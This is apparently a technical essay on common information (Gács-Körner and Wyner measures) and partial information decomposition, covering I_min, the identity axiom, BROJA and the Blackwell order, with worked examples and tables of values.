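Gács-Körner common information depends only on which entries of the joint table are zero. Suppose X1 in the shared-bit example still contains S, but the copy of S in X2 is wrong one time in a thousand. The wrong copies add edges between the two components, so the common information falls from 1 bit to 0, as it would if the copy were wrong one time in a billion.

| Distribution | Gács-Körner | I(X1;X2) | Wyner |
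|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared bit, copy of S wrong with probability 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Noisy copy, p = 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Gaussian pair, ρ = 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |

Wyner's measure barely changes in the second row. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), a cryptography paper, proves that it is uniformly continuous in the joint distribution, while the Gács-Körner value is discontinuous. The discontinuity is a serious problem for a theory of shared concepts, because measurements of real systems have errors and no finite sample can show that a pair of values never occurs. Two regions of a gas never determine the temperature exactly, so an exact common function would miss the variable that the theory is meant to capture.

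### Several equally good mediators

The constraint in Wyner's definition causes a different problem. The set of mediators is not convex, so a search that improves W step by step can get stuck at a local optimum. In the noisy copy, for example, W = X1 and W = X2 are both mediators. Their average is a W that copies X1 or X2 depending on a coin flip that is not recorded. Given W = 0, either variable can be 1 but both cannot, so they are dependent and this W is not a mediator.

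More than one variable W can attain the minimum in Wyner's definition. Let X1 be uniform on three values and X2 uniform on the two values that X1 did not take, so that six pairs are possible, each with probability 1/6. X1 and X2 must be independent given W, so the pairs that remain possible for any value of W must form a full rectangle in the table of pairs. The largest rectangle that avoids the pairs with X1 = X2 has two entries, so at most 1 bit of entropy remains in the pair once W is known. W therefore carries at least log₂ 6 − 1 ≈ 1.585 bits about the pair, and both W = X1 and W = X2 reach this minimum.

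These two optimal mediators are not relabellings of each other. Their mutual information is 0.585 bits out of 1.585, and their Gács-Körner common information is zero. Two agents could therefore each find a smallest possible explanation of the same data and still have quite different variables. Gács and Körner's J is unique, so this cannot happen with it, though in this example J is constant.

The rectangle bound comes from Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*. They build tables with n rows and the same number of equally likely entries in each row. If no rectangle has more entries than a single row, W = X1 is optimal and the value is log₂ n. If a larger rectangle exists, some mediator brings the value more than 1/(4N²) below log₂ n, where N is the number of positive entries. Computing the value would therefore solve the NP-complete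 problem of whether a bipartite graph contains a large biclique, a set of vertices on each side with every possible edge between them. Approximating the value to within 1/(8N²) is also NP-hard, and the problem stays hard when every entry is positive. Finding J, by contrast, takes one pass through the positive entries of the table.

Exact values of Wyner's common information are known for only a few families of distributions. One family comes from the erasure channel, which transmits a fair bit X1 but erases it with probability p. dit's *Wyner Common Information*, the documentation of an open-source routine that uses this case as a check, gives the value as 1 bit for p below ½ and the binary entropy h(p) otherwise. At p = 0.4, the mutual information is 0.6 bits, but the smallest mediator must still carry a full bit.

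### Allowing small errors

The obvious repair for the Gács-Körner measure is to let the two sides disagree slightly, as *Maximum Entropy Functions* (2016) does in studying the compression of separately observed sources. The label is a function f(X1), and X2 has to determine it only up to a tolerance, H(f(X1)|X2) ≤ δ. In the shared bit with one error in a thousand, knowing X2 leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about S, so the measure is again the full bit with a tolerance of 0.02. The repair works less well for the noisy copy. The only labels available are a constant and X1 itself, so the value is zero for any δ below 0.469 and 1 bit from there up.

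Karakasis and Saad describe another version, which allows a noisy label W and requires X1 and X2 to give the same forecast of W whenever they occur together. For discrete variables, requiring exact agreement gives no gain over the original measure, because the forecasts are again constant within each component and X1 therefore carries at most H(J) bits about W. In practice, a neural network learns W with a penalty on the difference between the two forecasts, and any gain must come from the small differences that the penalty allows.

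The usual relaxation of Wyner's measure lets some dependence remain, I(X1;X2|W) ≤ η. Huang and El Gamal (2024), in *Efficient Solvers for Wyner Common Information with Application to Multi-Modal Clustering*, rewrite the relaxed objective as a difference of two convex functions, for which standard iterative methods exist. They also propose the opposite relaxation, which keeps the conditional independence exact but lets the model's joint distribution differ slightly from the true one. With many observed variables, this second form needs much less computation because its number of parameters grows linearly with the number of variables instead of exponentially. In their tests, both solvers found more accurate solutions than earlier ones, but they are guaranteed only to converge to a local stationary point.

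One can also allow errors in the reconstruction instead of relaxing the conditions on the variable. This is necessary for continuous data, since an exact real number takes infinitely many bits. In the noisy copy, suppose each receiver may get a fraction Δ of its bits wrong. The smallest common message that keeps the total message length at its minimum stays at 0.873 bits for every Δ up to a = 0.0528. At Δ = a, the private messages are empty and both receivers reconstruct their bits from the common message alone. For Gaussian pairs with unit variance, the size of the smallest common message likewise stays constant up to a squared error of 1 − ρ. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (2026) develops lossy forms of both measures for a network that learns its messages from data, and shows that the two can differ.

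### Three or more variables

Both definitions extend to more than two variables. Adding a variable never increases the Gács-Körner value and never decreases Wyner's. This is because a common function must be computable from each variable alone, while a mediator must make all the variables independent of one another.

The dyadic and triadic distributions from the first section show how the two measures differ. In both distributions, every pair of variables shares 1 bit by either measure. For all three variables together, Wyner's measure is 3 bits in both cases, because the variables become independent only once W fixes every bit. The Gács-Körner value is 1 bit for the triadic distribution, where every variable contains S, and 0 for the dyadic one, where no bit appears in all three variables. The Gács-Körner measure can thus distinguish two distributions that no combination of entropies can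 distinguish, and it doesn't require choosing a target. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) uses the same common function in an account of information decomposition, the problem for which Williams and Beer designed PID.

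## Partial information decomposition as Williams and Beer proposed it

Both kinds of common information are zero for the two inputs of an AND gate, but the inputs overlap in what they reveal about the output. In 2010, Williams and Beer proposed a measure of such overlap as part of a scheme that divides the information that sources provide about a target into parts that add up to the total.

### Three equations for four atoms

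With two sources, the scheme has four parts, or atoms. PID redundancy R is the information about Y that each source supplies on its own. The unique information U1 comes from X1 but not from X2, and U2 comes from X2 but not from X1. Synergy S comes only from the two together. The atoms have to satisfy

- I(X1;Y) = R + U1
- I(X2;Y) = R + U2
- I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

The joint distribution fixes the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. Once someone supplies R, the rest follows:

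- U1 = I(X1;Y) − R
- U2 = I(X2;Y) − R
- S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y) + R

Raising R raises the synergy and lowers both unique terms by the same amount, which is why the mutual informations of AND gave only ranges for its redundancy and synergy. Defining any one of the four atoms determines the other three. Williams and Beer defined redundancy, while Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, started from unique information and arrived at the measure called BROJA.

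### The axioms

I∩(A1,…,Ak;Y) denotes the PID redundancy of the groups A1 to Ak, where each group is a single source or several sources taken together. The 2010 paper presents the following as properties of one particular measure, and later work treats them as axioms for any measure.

- Symmetry: the order of the groups makes no difference, so I∩(A1,A2;Y) = I∩(A2,A1;Y), and likewise for longer lists.
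- Self-redundancy: a single group shares all its information with itself, so I∩(A;Y) = I(A;Y).
- Monotonicity: a further group cannot increase the redundancy, so I∩(A1,…,Ak;Y) ≤ I∩(A1,…,Ak−1;Y). The two sides are equal if Ak contains one of the groups already on the list.

*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) traces Williams and Beer's axioms for redundancy to the intersection of sets. Intersection also doesn't depend on the order of the sets, returns a set unchanged when it is intersected with itself, and never grows when another set is included. The self-redundancy axiom connects this analogy to Shannon's theory by setting the redundancy of a single source equal to its mutual information with the target.

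It follows that the redundancy of several groups is at most the information that each of them supplies. The redundancy is also never negative. If we add the empty group to the list, every other group contains it, so we can drop all the others by the equality clause. The redundancy of the longer list is therefore I(∅;Y) = 0. Adding a group cannot increase the redundancy, so the original redundancy was at least 0.

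For XOR, the axioms fully determine the decomposition. Neither source alone provides any information about the target, so R = 0 and S = 1. For AND, the axioms leave the same range as before, and for the two-bit copy they allow any R from 0 to 1 bit. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches to resolving this ambiguity and find no general agreement on which is best.

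### The redundancy lattice

With three sources, some information may be available either from X1 alone or from X2 and X3 together, which is a mixture of redundancy and synergy. Williams and Beer list all such possibilities by taking every collection of groups of sources and discarding those in which one group contains another. If a collection includes both X1 and the pair (X1,X2), the pair is unnecessary because any information available from X1 is also available from the pair.

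For two sources, this leaves four collections: {1}{2}, {1}, {2} and {12}. They correspond to redundancy, the two unique atoms and synergy. For three sources it leaves 18, which fall into eight kinds.

| Example | How many of this kind | The atom is information available from |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | any one source |
| {1}{2} | 3 | either of two sources, but not the remaining one |
| {1}{23} | 3 | one source, or the other two together, but neither of those two alone |
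| {1} | 3 | one source, but not the other two even together |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | any pair of sources, but no single source |
| {12}{13} | 3 | two of the three pairs, but no single source |
| {12} | 3 | one pair only |
| {123} | 1 | all three sources together and nothing less |

One collection lies below another if every group in the upper collection contains some group in the lower one. So {1}{2} lies below {1}{23}, because anything that X1 and X2 both supply is also available from X1 and from the pair (X2,X3). This ordering is a lattice, meaning that any two collections have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The collection of all the single sources is at the bottom, and the group of all sources is at the top.

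The redundancy of a collection α includes every atom at or below α. If Π(β;Y) is the atom that belongs to collection β,

I∩(α;Y) = Σ Π(β;Y), summed over all β at or below α.

Möbius inversion solves these equations for the atoms. One starts at the bottom, where the atom equals the redundancy, and works upwards, each time subtracting the atoms already found:

Π(α;Y) = I∩(α;Y) − Σ Π(β;Y), summed over all β strictly below α.

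For two sources, this gives back the formulas for U1, U2 and S. For three sources, the collections strictly below {1}{23} are {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {1}{2}{3}. Subtracting their atoms gives

Π({1}{23}) = I∩({1},{23}) − I∩({1},{2}) − I∩({1},{3}) + I∩({1},{2},{3}).

Suppose X2 and X3 are independent fair bits, X1 is their XOR, and the target is a copy of X1. X1 determines the target, as do X2 and X3 together, so the first term should be 1 bit. The other terms are zero because neither X2 nor X3 alone gives any information about the target, so the whole bit belongs to the atom {1}{23}.

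The lattice has 4 atoms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 5 × 10²² for eight. Williams and Beer call this rapid growth an obvious obstacle to applying the method.

### Atoms as parts

Gutknecht and colleagues reach the same lattice without starting from redundancy. They identify an atom by asking, for each group of sources, whether the atom is part of the information that the group supplies. Synergy between two sources, for instance, is part of I(X1,X2;Y) but not of I(X1;Y) or I(X2;Y). A list of yes-or-no answers describes a possible atom if it obeys these rules:

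1. No atom is part of the information in the empty group.
2. Every atom is part of the information in the full set of sources.
3. An atom that is part of one group's information is also part of the information in any larger group.

The number of atoms is therefore the number of such lists. The number of lists that obey rule 3 is called a Dedekind number, and for three sources it is 20. The other two rules exclude the list with only yeses and the list with only noes, which leaves 18. Each remaining list corresponds to a collection in the lattice, made up of the groups with a yes that contain no smaller group with a yes.

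To give the atoms sizes, Gutknecht and colleagues assume that any quantity made up of atoms is their sum. Each non-empty group of sources then gives one equation for its mutual information. Three sources have seven such groups but 18 atoms, so 11 more equations are needed. Gutknecht and colleagues define the redundancy of several groups as the sum of the atoms that are part of every group's information. Three sources allow 11 redundancies between two or more groups, which supply the missing equations.

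Most of the axioms become theorems on this account. Symmetry holds because whether an atom is part of every group's information does not depend on the order of the groups. Self-redundancy holds because the sum for a single group is its mutual information. The equality in monotonicity holds because adding a group that contains one already on the list excludes no atoms.

The inequality does not follow, and Gutknecht and colleagues reject it. Adding a group can only remove atoms from the sum, but this lowers the sum only if the removed atoms have a positive total. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, mention misinformation as a possible reason for the inequality to fail, since a source can sometimes make the target's true value look less likely.

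The account explains better than the original what the atoms mean and why there are 18 of them. It also shows that redundancy has no special status, because a measure of synergy defined for every collection could supply the missing equations too. It does not determine the size of any atom, which Williams and Beer needed a formula to calculate.

### I_min

Mutual information is an average over the values of the target, and two sources can have the same average while being informative about different values. Williams and Beer therefore compare the sources one target value at a time. The specific information that a group A supplies about the value y is

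I(Y=y;A) = Σ p(a|y) log₂ [p(y|a)/p(y)], summed over the values a of A.

This is the average number of bits by which A makes y less surprising in the cases where y is the true value. Its average over y is I(A;Y). It equals the KL divergence between p(a|y) and p(a), so it is never negative. Their measure of redundancy takes the smallest specific information for each y and averages the results:

I_min(A1,…,Ak;Y) = Σ p(y) minᵢ I(Y=y;Aᵢ), summed over the values y of Y.

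One of Williams and Beer's examples shows why the order of these steps matters. The target is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. X1 is 1 when the target is 2 and 0 otherwise, and X2 is 1 when the target is 1 and 0 otherwise. Each source supplies 0.918 bits on average, so taking the minimum after averaging would give 0.918 bits of redundancy and no unique information. I_min takes the minimum for each target value first. X1 supplies 1.585 bits about the value 2 and 0.585 bits about each of the others, while X2 supplies 1.585 bits about the value 1 and 0.585 bits about each of the others. The minimum is 0.585 bits for every value, so I_min gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, which leaves 0.333 bits unique to each source and 0.333 bits of synergy.

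The same example shows how much the decomposition depends on which variable is the target. If X1 is the target and Y and X2 are the sources, the synergy is zero, because Y alone determines X1 and adding X2 gives no further information about it.

For XOR, p(y|x1) always equals p(y), so every specific information is zero and so is I_min.

For AND, the sources are interchangeable, so it is enough to look at X1. When the output is 1, X1 must be 1, and seeing this raises the probability of the output from ¼ to ½, which is worth 1 bit. When the output is 0, X1 is 0 in two thirds of cases. This raises the probability from ¾ to 1 and is worth 0.415 bits. In the remaining third, X1 is 1, and the probability of the true output drops from ¾ to ½, at a loss of 0.585 bits. The average for output 0 is 0.082 bits. So

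I_min = ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311 bits,

which is everything that either input supplies.

In the two-bit copy, every target value has probability ¼. Seeing either source raises the probability of the true value to ½, so each source supplies 1 bit about every value, and I_min is 1 bit.

| Target | Redundancy (I_min) | Unique to X1 | Unique to X2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
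| AND | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Williams and Beer prove that I_min never produces a negative atom, for any number of sources. To see why, we can draw each group's specific information for a fixed value y as a segment of a line starting at zero. Adding sources to a group never shortens its segment. The redundancy of several groups is the length of their overlap, which is the shortest segment. An atom is the length of a stretch that some segments cover and others do not, so it cannot be negative.

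### Equal amounts, different content

The picture also shows what is wrong with I_min. Segments that start at zero always overlap, so I_min counts any two sources that both supply information about y as sharing some of it, even if they supply different information.

In the two-bit copy, the sources supply different bits, but I_min counts them as shared. Harder, Salge and Polani, in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, object that I_min compares only how much information each source gives, not what that information is about. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) calls this the "two-bit copy problem".

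The synergy under I_min is just as odd. The target is only two independent bits side by side, yet half of its information counts as requiring both sources at once.

The problem is worse for the noisy copy with flip probability p when the target is the pair (X1,X2). The sources are identical at p = 0 and independent at p = ½, but each is always a fair bit, and observing it always doubles the probability of the true pair. I_min is therefore 1 bit for every p, regardless of how strongly the sources depend on each other.

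### The identity axiom

Harder and colleagues proposed a further axiom to rule this out. If the target is the pair of sources itself, PID redundancy should equal their mutual information:

I∩(X1,X2;(X1,X2)) = I(X1;X2).

For the two-bit copy, this makes the redundancy zero and assigns 1 bit of unique information to each source. For the noisy copy with p = 0.1, it gives 0.531 bits of redundancy and 0.469 bits unique to each source. The synergy is zero in both cases. Whenever the target is the pair, the formula for S reduces to R − I(X1;X2), so the axiom is equivalent to requiring that copying creates no synergy.

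They also supplied a measure that satisfies it. For each value of X1, they approximate the forecast p(y|x1) by the mixture of X2's forecasts closest to it in KL divergence, and count only the information that this mixture contains. The redundancy is the smaller of this quantity and the same quantity with the sources exchanged. In the two-bit copy, the closest mixture weights both of X2's forecasts equally. All four target values are then equally likely, as they are before either source is observed, so the redundancy is zero. In AND, the two inputs give the same forecasts, so the redundancy is 0.311 bits, as with I_min. The construction works only for two sources.

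The argument for the axiom is that a copy keeps different inputs distinct, so any redundancy about the pair must already exist between the sources. AND, by contrast, can create redundancy between independent inputs because different inputs lead to the same output. Liardi and colleagues give an empirical version of the argument. If two time series each depend strongly on their own past and hardly at all on each other's, one would expect the two past states (the sources) to provide mostly unique information about the joint future state (the target), with little redundancy.

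Opponents reply that the argument depends on labels. We can rename the target values (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) as A, B, C and D without changing any probability, and then the target no longer has a first and second component for the sources to reveal. This removes one motivation for the axiom but does not refute it. X1 still separates A and B from C and D, X2 still separates A and C from B and D, and the measure of Harder and colleagues gives zero whatever the labels are.

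The relabelled version raises a better objection, which Liardi and colleagues report from Finn and Lizier. Suppose both sources are 0, so the target is A. X1 rules out C and D, and X2 rules out B and D, so either source alone excludes D. Excluding one of four equally likely values gives log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits of information. Matthias and colleagues give this as the redundancy of the two-bit copy under the measure that Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh favour. That measure counts what one learns from the statement "X1 has this value or X2 has that value", without knowing which half is true.

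Hardly anyone defends the full bit. *On extractable shared information* (2017) mentions a game-theoretic example in which independent variables do share information, but still treats 1 bit as too much. The choice between 0 and 0.415 depends on what one wants redundancy to mean. Zero is right for someone looking for a variable that both sources contain. Someone who asks what can be concluded from one source without knowing which one it is has good reason to count the exclusion of D, which gives 0.415.

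The identity axiom is harder to defend when the sources are correlated. Liardi and colleagues report the complaint that it does not allow for uncertainty that arises only when the two variables are taken together. Some researchers therefore accept only a weaker axiom, independent identity, which requires zero redundancy about the pair when the sources are independent. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) notes that identity implies the weaker axiom but not the reverse, and that I_min violates both. The weaker axiom sets the redundancy of the two-bit copy to zero but does not determine that of the noisy copy. The full axiom gives the noisy copy a positive PID redundancy although its Gács-Körner common information is zero, so PID redundancy need not correspond to a shared variable. With three or more sources, even the weaker axiom conflicts with the requirement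 that atoms be non-negative.

Another complaint about I_min is that redundancy can fall when the target becomes more detailed, which seems strange because the new target includes the old one. Let Y and Z be independent fair bits. When Z is 0, X1 copies Y and X2 is a fresh coin flip, and when Z is 1 they swap roles. Each source agrees with Y three quarters of the time, so I_min gives 0.189 bits of redundancy about Y. If the target is (Y,Z), I_min drops to zero, because for each value of the target, one source is uninformative.

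This cannot count against I_min alone, because anyone who accepts the identity axiom and thinks that AND contains redundancy must also accept that a more detailed target can reduce redundancy. The output of AND is a function of its inputs, so the pair (X1,X2) is a more detailed target than the output. The inputs are independent, so the identity axiom sets the redundancy about the pair to zero. If more detail could never reduce redundancy, the redundancy about the output would also have to be zero. With Harder and colleagues' measure, redundancy instead falls from 0.311 bits to zero when the target changes from the output to the pair. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) found in *Reconsidering unique information* that BROJA's redundancy can also fall in this way.

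## Unique information from decision problems

I_min compares how many bits each source supplies about each target value. Bertschinger and colleagues instead compare how useful the sources are for making decisions. They define a source as having unique information if, for at least one decision about the target, someone who sees only that source can do better than someone who sees only the other. In the two-bit copy, someone guessing the first bit is always right with X1 and right half the time with X2. The reverse is true for the second bit, so each source has unique information.

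### Decisions and the Blackwell order

A decision problem consists of a distribution over the target, a set of actions, and a reward for each combination of action and target value. Someone who sees x1 picks the action with the highest expected reward under the forecast p(y|x1). X1's worth in that problem is the average of this expected reward over all x1. X1 has no unique information if X2 is worth at least as much in every problem.

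Nobody can check every decision problem, but a theorem makes this unnecessary. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, explain Blackwell's result of 1953 that X2 is worth at least as much as X1 in every decision problem about Y exactly when one can imitate X1 by adding noise to X2. This means that some conditional distribution λ satisfies

p(x1|y) = Σ λ(x1|x2) p(x2|y), summed over x2, for every x1 and y.

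X1 then ranks at or below X2 in the Blackwell order. One direction of the theorem holds because someone with X2 can add the noise and then act as if they had seen X1. The condition does not involve the prior p(y), so the ranking does not depend on how likely each target value is, provided all of them are possible.

By the data processing inequality, a source that ranks below another supplies no more mutual information about the target. But a source that supplies less mutual information need not rank lower. Let Y be a fair bit, let X1 be Y flipped with probability 0.1, and let X2 equal Y with probability 0.6 and be blank otherwise. X1 supplies 0.531 bits about Y and X2 supplies 0.6, yet someone who has to guess Y is right 90 per cent of the time with X1 and only 80 per cent with X2. X2 is more useful if a right guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −20 and declining to guess scores 0. The best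 strategy with X1 is then to decline every time, while guessing only when X2 is not blank scores 0.6 on average. Neither source ranks above the other, so each has unique information about Y.

### From the order to an amount

The Blackwell order determines only whether unique information is zero. To measure its amount, Bertschinger and colleagues assume that unique information, and with it PID redundancy, depends only on the distributions of the pairs (X1,Y) and (X2,Y). They assume this because each person in the comparison sees one source, so the rewards depend only on these two distributions. The rest of the joint distribution can affect only the synergy.

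Let q range over all joint distributions of X1, X2 and Y that have the same two pair distributions as the true one. The BROJA measures are

- U1 = min I_q(Y;X1|X2)
- U2 = min I_q(Y;X2|X1)
- R = I(X1;Y) − U1
- S = I(X1,X2;Y) − min I_q(X1,X2;Y)

The same q solves all three minimisations. By the chain rule, I_q(X1,X2;Y) = I(X2;Y) + I_q(Y;X1|X2), and every q has the same first term.

In the example with flips and blanks, X1 can add information only when X2 is blank, which is 40 per cent of the time. The best q puts all of X1's errors in those cases, so X1 is wrong in a quarter of them. This gives U1 = 0.4 × (1 − h(0.25)) = 0.075 bits, where h is the entropy of a biased coin. Then R = 0.456 bits and U2 = 0.144 bits.

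U1 is zero exactly when X1 ranks at or below X2. If some q makes Y and X1 independent given X2, then q(x1|x2) is the noise that turns X2 into an imitation of X1. Conversely, any such imitation defines a q with this independence. *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) stresses that the decision argument justifies only the distinction between zero and non-zero U1, so the 0.075 bits above do not correspond to any particular gain in reward.

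The minimum follows from the assumption plus one further choice. If R, U1 and U2 depend only on the pair distributions, they are the same for every q. Synergy cannot be negative, so R + U1 + U2 is at most I_q(X1,X2;Y) for every q, including the smallest. BROJA makes the further choice of setting the sum equal to that smallest value. Any other non-negative, continuous decomposition that respects the assumption has at least as much redundancy and synergy as BROJA, and at most as much unique information. Bertschinger and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that synergy belongs to the three variables jointly. Under any other choice, one could sometimes infer from the pair distributions alone that synergy exists.

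Griffith and Koch started from the saying that a whole can exceed the sum of its parts and arrived at the same minimisation. The sum counts redundant information twice, so they replaced it with the union, the information available from at least one source. They measured the union by the smallest I_q(X1,X2;Y) and defined synergy as the total information minus the union.

### The test distributions

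For AND, the pair distributions leave one free number, α:

| X1 | X2 | Y | Probability under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ + α |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ − α |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ − α |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | α |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |

The true distribution has α = 0. Raising α makes the inputs agree more often, and the input pair (1,1) no longer guarantees an output of 1. The derivative of I_q(X1,X2;Y) with respect to α is log₂[α/(¼ + α)], which is always negative, so the minimum is at the largest possible value, α = ¼. There the inputs are always equal, so the pair supplies the same 0.311 bits as each input alone. The unique information is therefore zero, R is 0.311 bits, and S is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

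Griffith and Koch had no exact solution, so they used the q in which the inputs are independent given the output (α = 1/12). Under this q, the pair supplies 0.541 bits, which showed only that the synergy is at least 0.270 bits.

For XOR, each source is independent of the target, so one allowed q makes all three variables independent. The minimum is therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergy. In the two-bit copy, the target determines both sources, so the pair distributions fix the joint distribution and only one q is allowed. The same holds for the noisy copy when the target is (X1,X2).

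| Target | PID redundancy | Unique to X1 | Unique to X2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy copy, target (X1,X2) | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

The last two rows satisfy the identity axiom. BROJA is also additive over independent parts, so it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy in the example with target (S, A XOR B), where co-information is zero.

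The measure of Harder and colleagues gives the same values in all these cases. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that this measure and BROJA always agree on whether redundancy is zero and on whether unique information is zero, but the amounts can differ. For two partly correlated dice, X1 and X2, and the target X1 + αX2, with α a whole number from 1 to 6, the measures coincide when α is 1, 5 or 6. For other values of α, BROJA's redundancy is never larger than that of Harder and colleagues. Bertschinger and colleagues had no argument for which result is more intuitive.

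### Should the correlation between sources matter?

The AND calculation replaces two independent inputs with two identical ones. Liardi and colleagues report a criticism that BROJA overestimates redundancy because it inflates the correlation between the sources in this way. They also report that Ince considered the decision problems too restrictive, and that the pairwise assumption can fail in a broader game-theoretic setting.

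Suppose X1 and X2 are each a copy of a fair bit Y, flipped with probability 0.1. If the errors always coincide, the two sources are identical and together provide 0.531 bits about Y. If the errors are independent, they together provide 0.742 bits. Each source has the same joint distribution with Y in both cases, so BROJA gives 0.531 bits of redundancy in both and counts the extra 0.211 bits in the second as synergy. Anyone who considers independent confirmation a separate contribution from each source will think this is wrong.

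Each source can imitate the other here, so any measure that ties zero unique information to the Blackwell order gives 0.531 bits of redundancy, even if it rejects the pairwise assumption. Liardi and colleagues note that this tie and the pairwise assumption are logically independent in general. Assigning less redundancy to the sources with independent errors requires giving up both, and accepting that a source can have unique information that helps in no decision. The same is true for AND. The pairwise assumption matters on its own only when at least one source has an advantage in some decision, because the order then does not determine the amounts.

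Without the assumption, BROJA's redundancy is no longer a lower bound on that of other measures. An experimenter who recorded each source with the target in separate sessions could also no longer calculate redundancy or unique information. I find the assumption reasonable for someone who will have access to only one source, but much less so for someone who wants to describe how a system with both sources works.

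### More detailed targets

BROJA's redundancy can fall when the target becomes more detailed. In the two-bit copy, it is 0.5 bits if the target is only the number of ones, but zero if the target is the full pair of bits. *On extractable shared information* proposes taking the largest redundancy about any function of the target instead, which gives 0.5 bits for the two-bit copy. The same paper proves that this change loses the connection to the Blackwell order, and that no two-source decomposition can keep that connection while also preventing redundancy from falling as the target becomes more detailed.

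The proof splits the output 0 of an AND gate into two values, 0a and 0b. The split depends on X2, and X1 gives no further information about which of the two values occurs. X1 therefore gives 0.311 bits about the detailed target, the same as about the plain output. All 0.311 bits are redundant for the plain output, because X2 can imitate X1. X1 distinguishes 0b from 1 better than X2 does, so X2 can't imitate it for the detailed target. Some of X1's information about the detailed target is therefore unique, and since the total is unchanged, the redundancy must be lower.

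*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* makes a related objection to the synergy measure, which is that adding a variable to the target can raise the synergy by an arbitrarily large amount.

### Computing the measure

The minimisation is a convex program, because I_q(X1,X2;Y) is convex in q and the allowed distributions form a polytope. Any local minimum is therefore a global one. If every combination of values is possible, the polytope has |Y|(|X1| − 1)(|X2| − 1) dimensions, where |Y| is the number of values of Y.

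In practice, a standard optimiser can still fail on this problem. For XOR, the polytope is a square. The objective is zero along one diagonal and rises to 1 bit at the ends of the other. Bertschinger and colleagues found that Mathematica's general-purpose minimiser did not always reach the optimum on this square. The boundary also makes optimisation harder, because the derivatives contain logarithms of probabilities that may go to zero. At the AND optimum, two of the probabilities in the table are zero, and the general formula for the derivative contains 0 divided by 0.

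*BROJA-2PID* (2018) describes a solver that recasts the task as a cone program, a generalisation of linear programming for which specialised software exists. Its developers tried many methods and found this one the most robust, although not the fastest. (Estimating the pair distributions from samples is a separate problem.)

If the variables are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number, the decomposition can be computed without an optimiser. Each source is then equivalent to the target plus Gaussian noise, so adding more noise to the better source simulates the worse one. The worse source therefore has no unique information, and R is the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y). Liardi and colleagues note that I_min and Harder and colleagues' measure give the same decomposition here. For example, if Y is the sum of two independent standard Gaussian sources and independent standard Gaussian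 noise, R is 0.292 bits, S is 0.5 bits, and neither source has unique information.

When the target has several components, one source may be more accurate about the first and the other about the second, so neither source necessarily ranks above the other. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) uses separate measures of redundancy and union information for this case, and neither measure determines the other.

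### A third source

BROJA's redundancy covers only two sources. Bertschinger and colleagues could not extend it to three within Williams and Beer's lattice, because the identity axiom is incompatible with keeping all atoms non-negative there. Griffith and Koch's union information and the synergy they derive from it work for any number of sources. One can also calculate the unique information of one source relative to all the others taken together, and adding more sources never increases it.

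Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, questions whether redundancy should be calculated from union information. The size of the overlap between two sets is the sum of their sizes minus the size of their union, and BROJA's redundancy follows the same rule. Kolchinsky argues that the analogy with sets gives no formal reason to expect this rule to hold for information, and defines redundancy and union information separately.

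### An amount without a variable

BROJA calculates redundancy by subtraction, so there may be no variable that carries the redundant information. In the noisy copy with target (X1,X2), 0.531 bits count as redundant, but the only common function of X1 and X2 is a constant.

If X1 and X2 can each produce a variable Q with the same distribution given the target, then any values of X1 and X2 that occur together must give the same distribution for Q. Karakasis and Saad's noisy version of common information has the same condition, so Q again carries no information about the sources, even though noise is allowed.

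If the target is X1 alone, the redundancy is still 0.531 bits, but now a variable corresponds to it. X2 carries that much information about X1, and someone who sees X1 can imitate X2 by flipping X1 with probability 0.1.

In the example with flips and blanks, such a variable exists but carries too little information about Y. The most informative variable that can be simulated from either source alone is a copy of Y that is blank a quarter of the time and wrong in 10 per cent of the other cases. It carries 0.398 bits about Y, less than BROJA's redundancy of 0.456 bits.

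Two observers who each see one source may both be able to imitate a variable, yet not agree on its value. In AND, X1 and X2 have the same relation to the output, so each observer can produce a variable with 0.311 bits about it. Those two variables are X1 and X2 themselves, which are independent and match only half the time. The condition for a redund is stricter, because each observed variable must at least approximately determine the value of the same latent.

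Kolchinsky defines redundancy as the largest amount of information about the target in any variable that ranks at or below every source in the Blackwell order. Bertschinger and Rauh proved that this order is not a lattice, so there may be no such variable that ranks above all the others. The definition avoids this problem because it compares the variables by their mutual information with the target. When the target is (X1,X2), Kolchinsky's redundancy equals the Gács-Körner common information, so it is also discontinuous. BROJA's redundancy in the noisy copy instead falls gradually as errors become more common.

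## Redundancy as an information bottleneck

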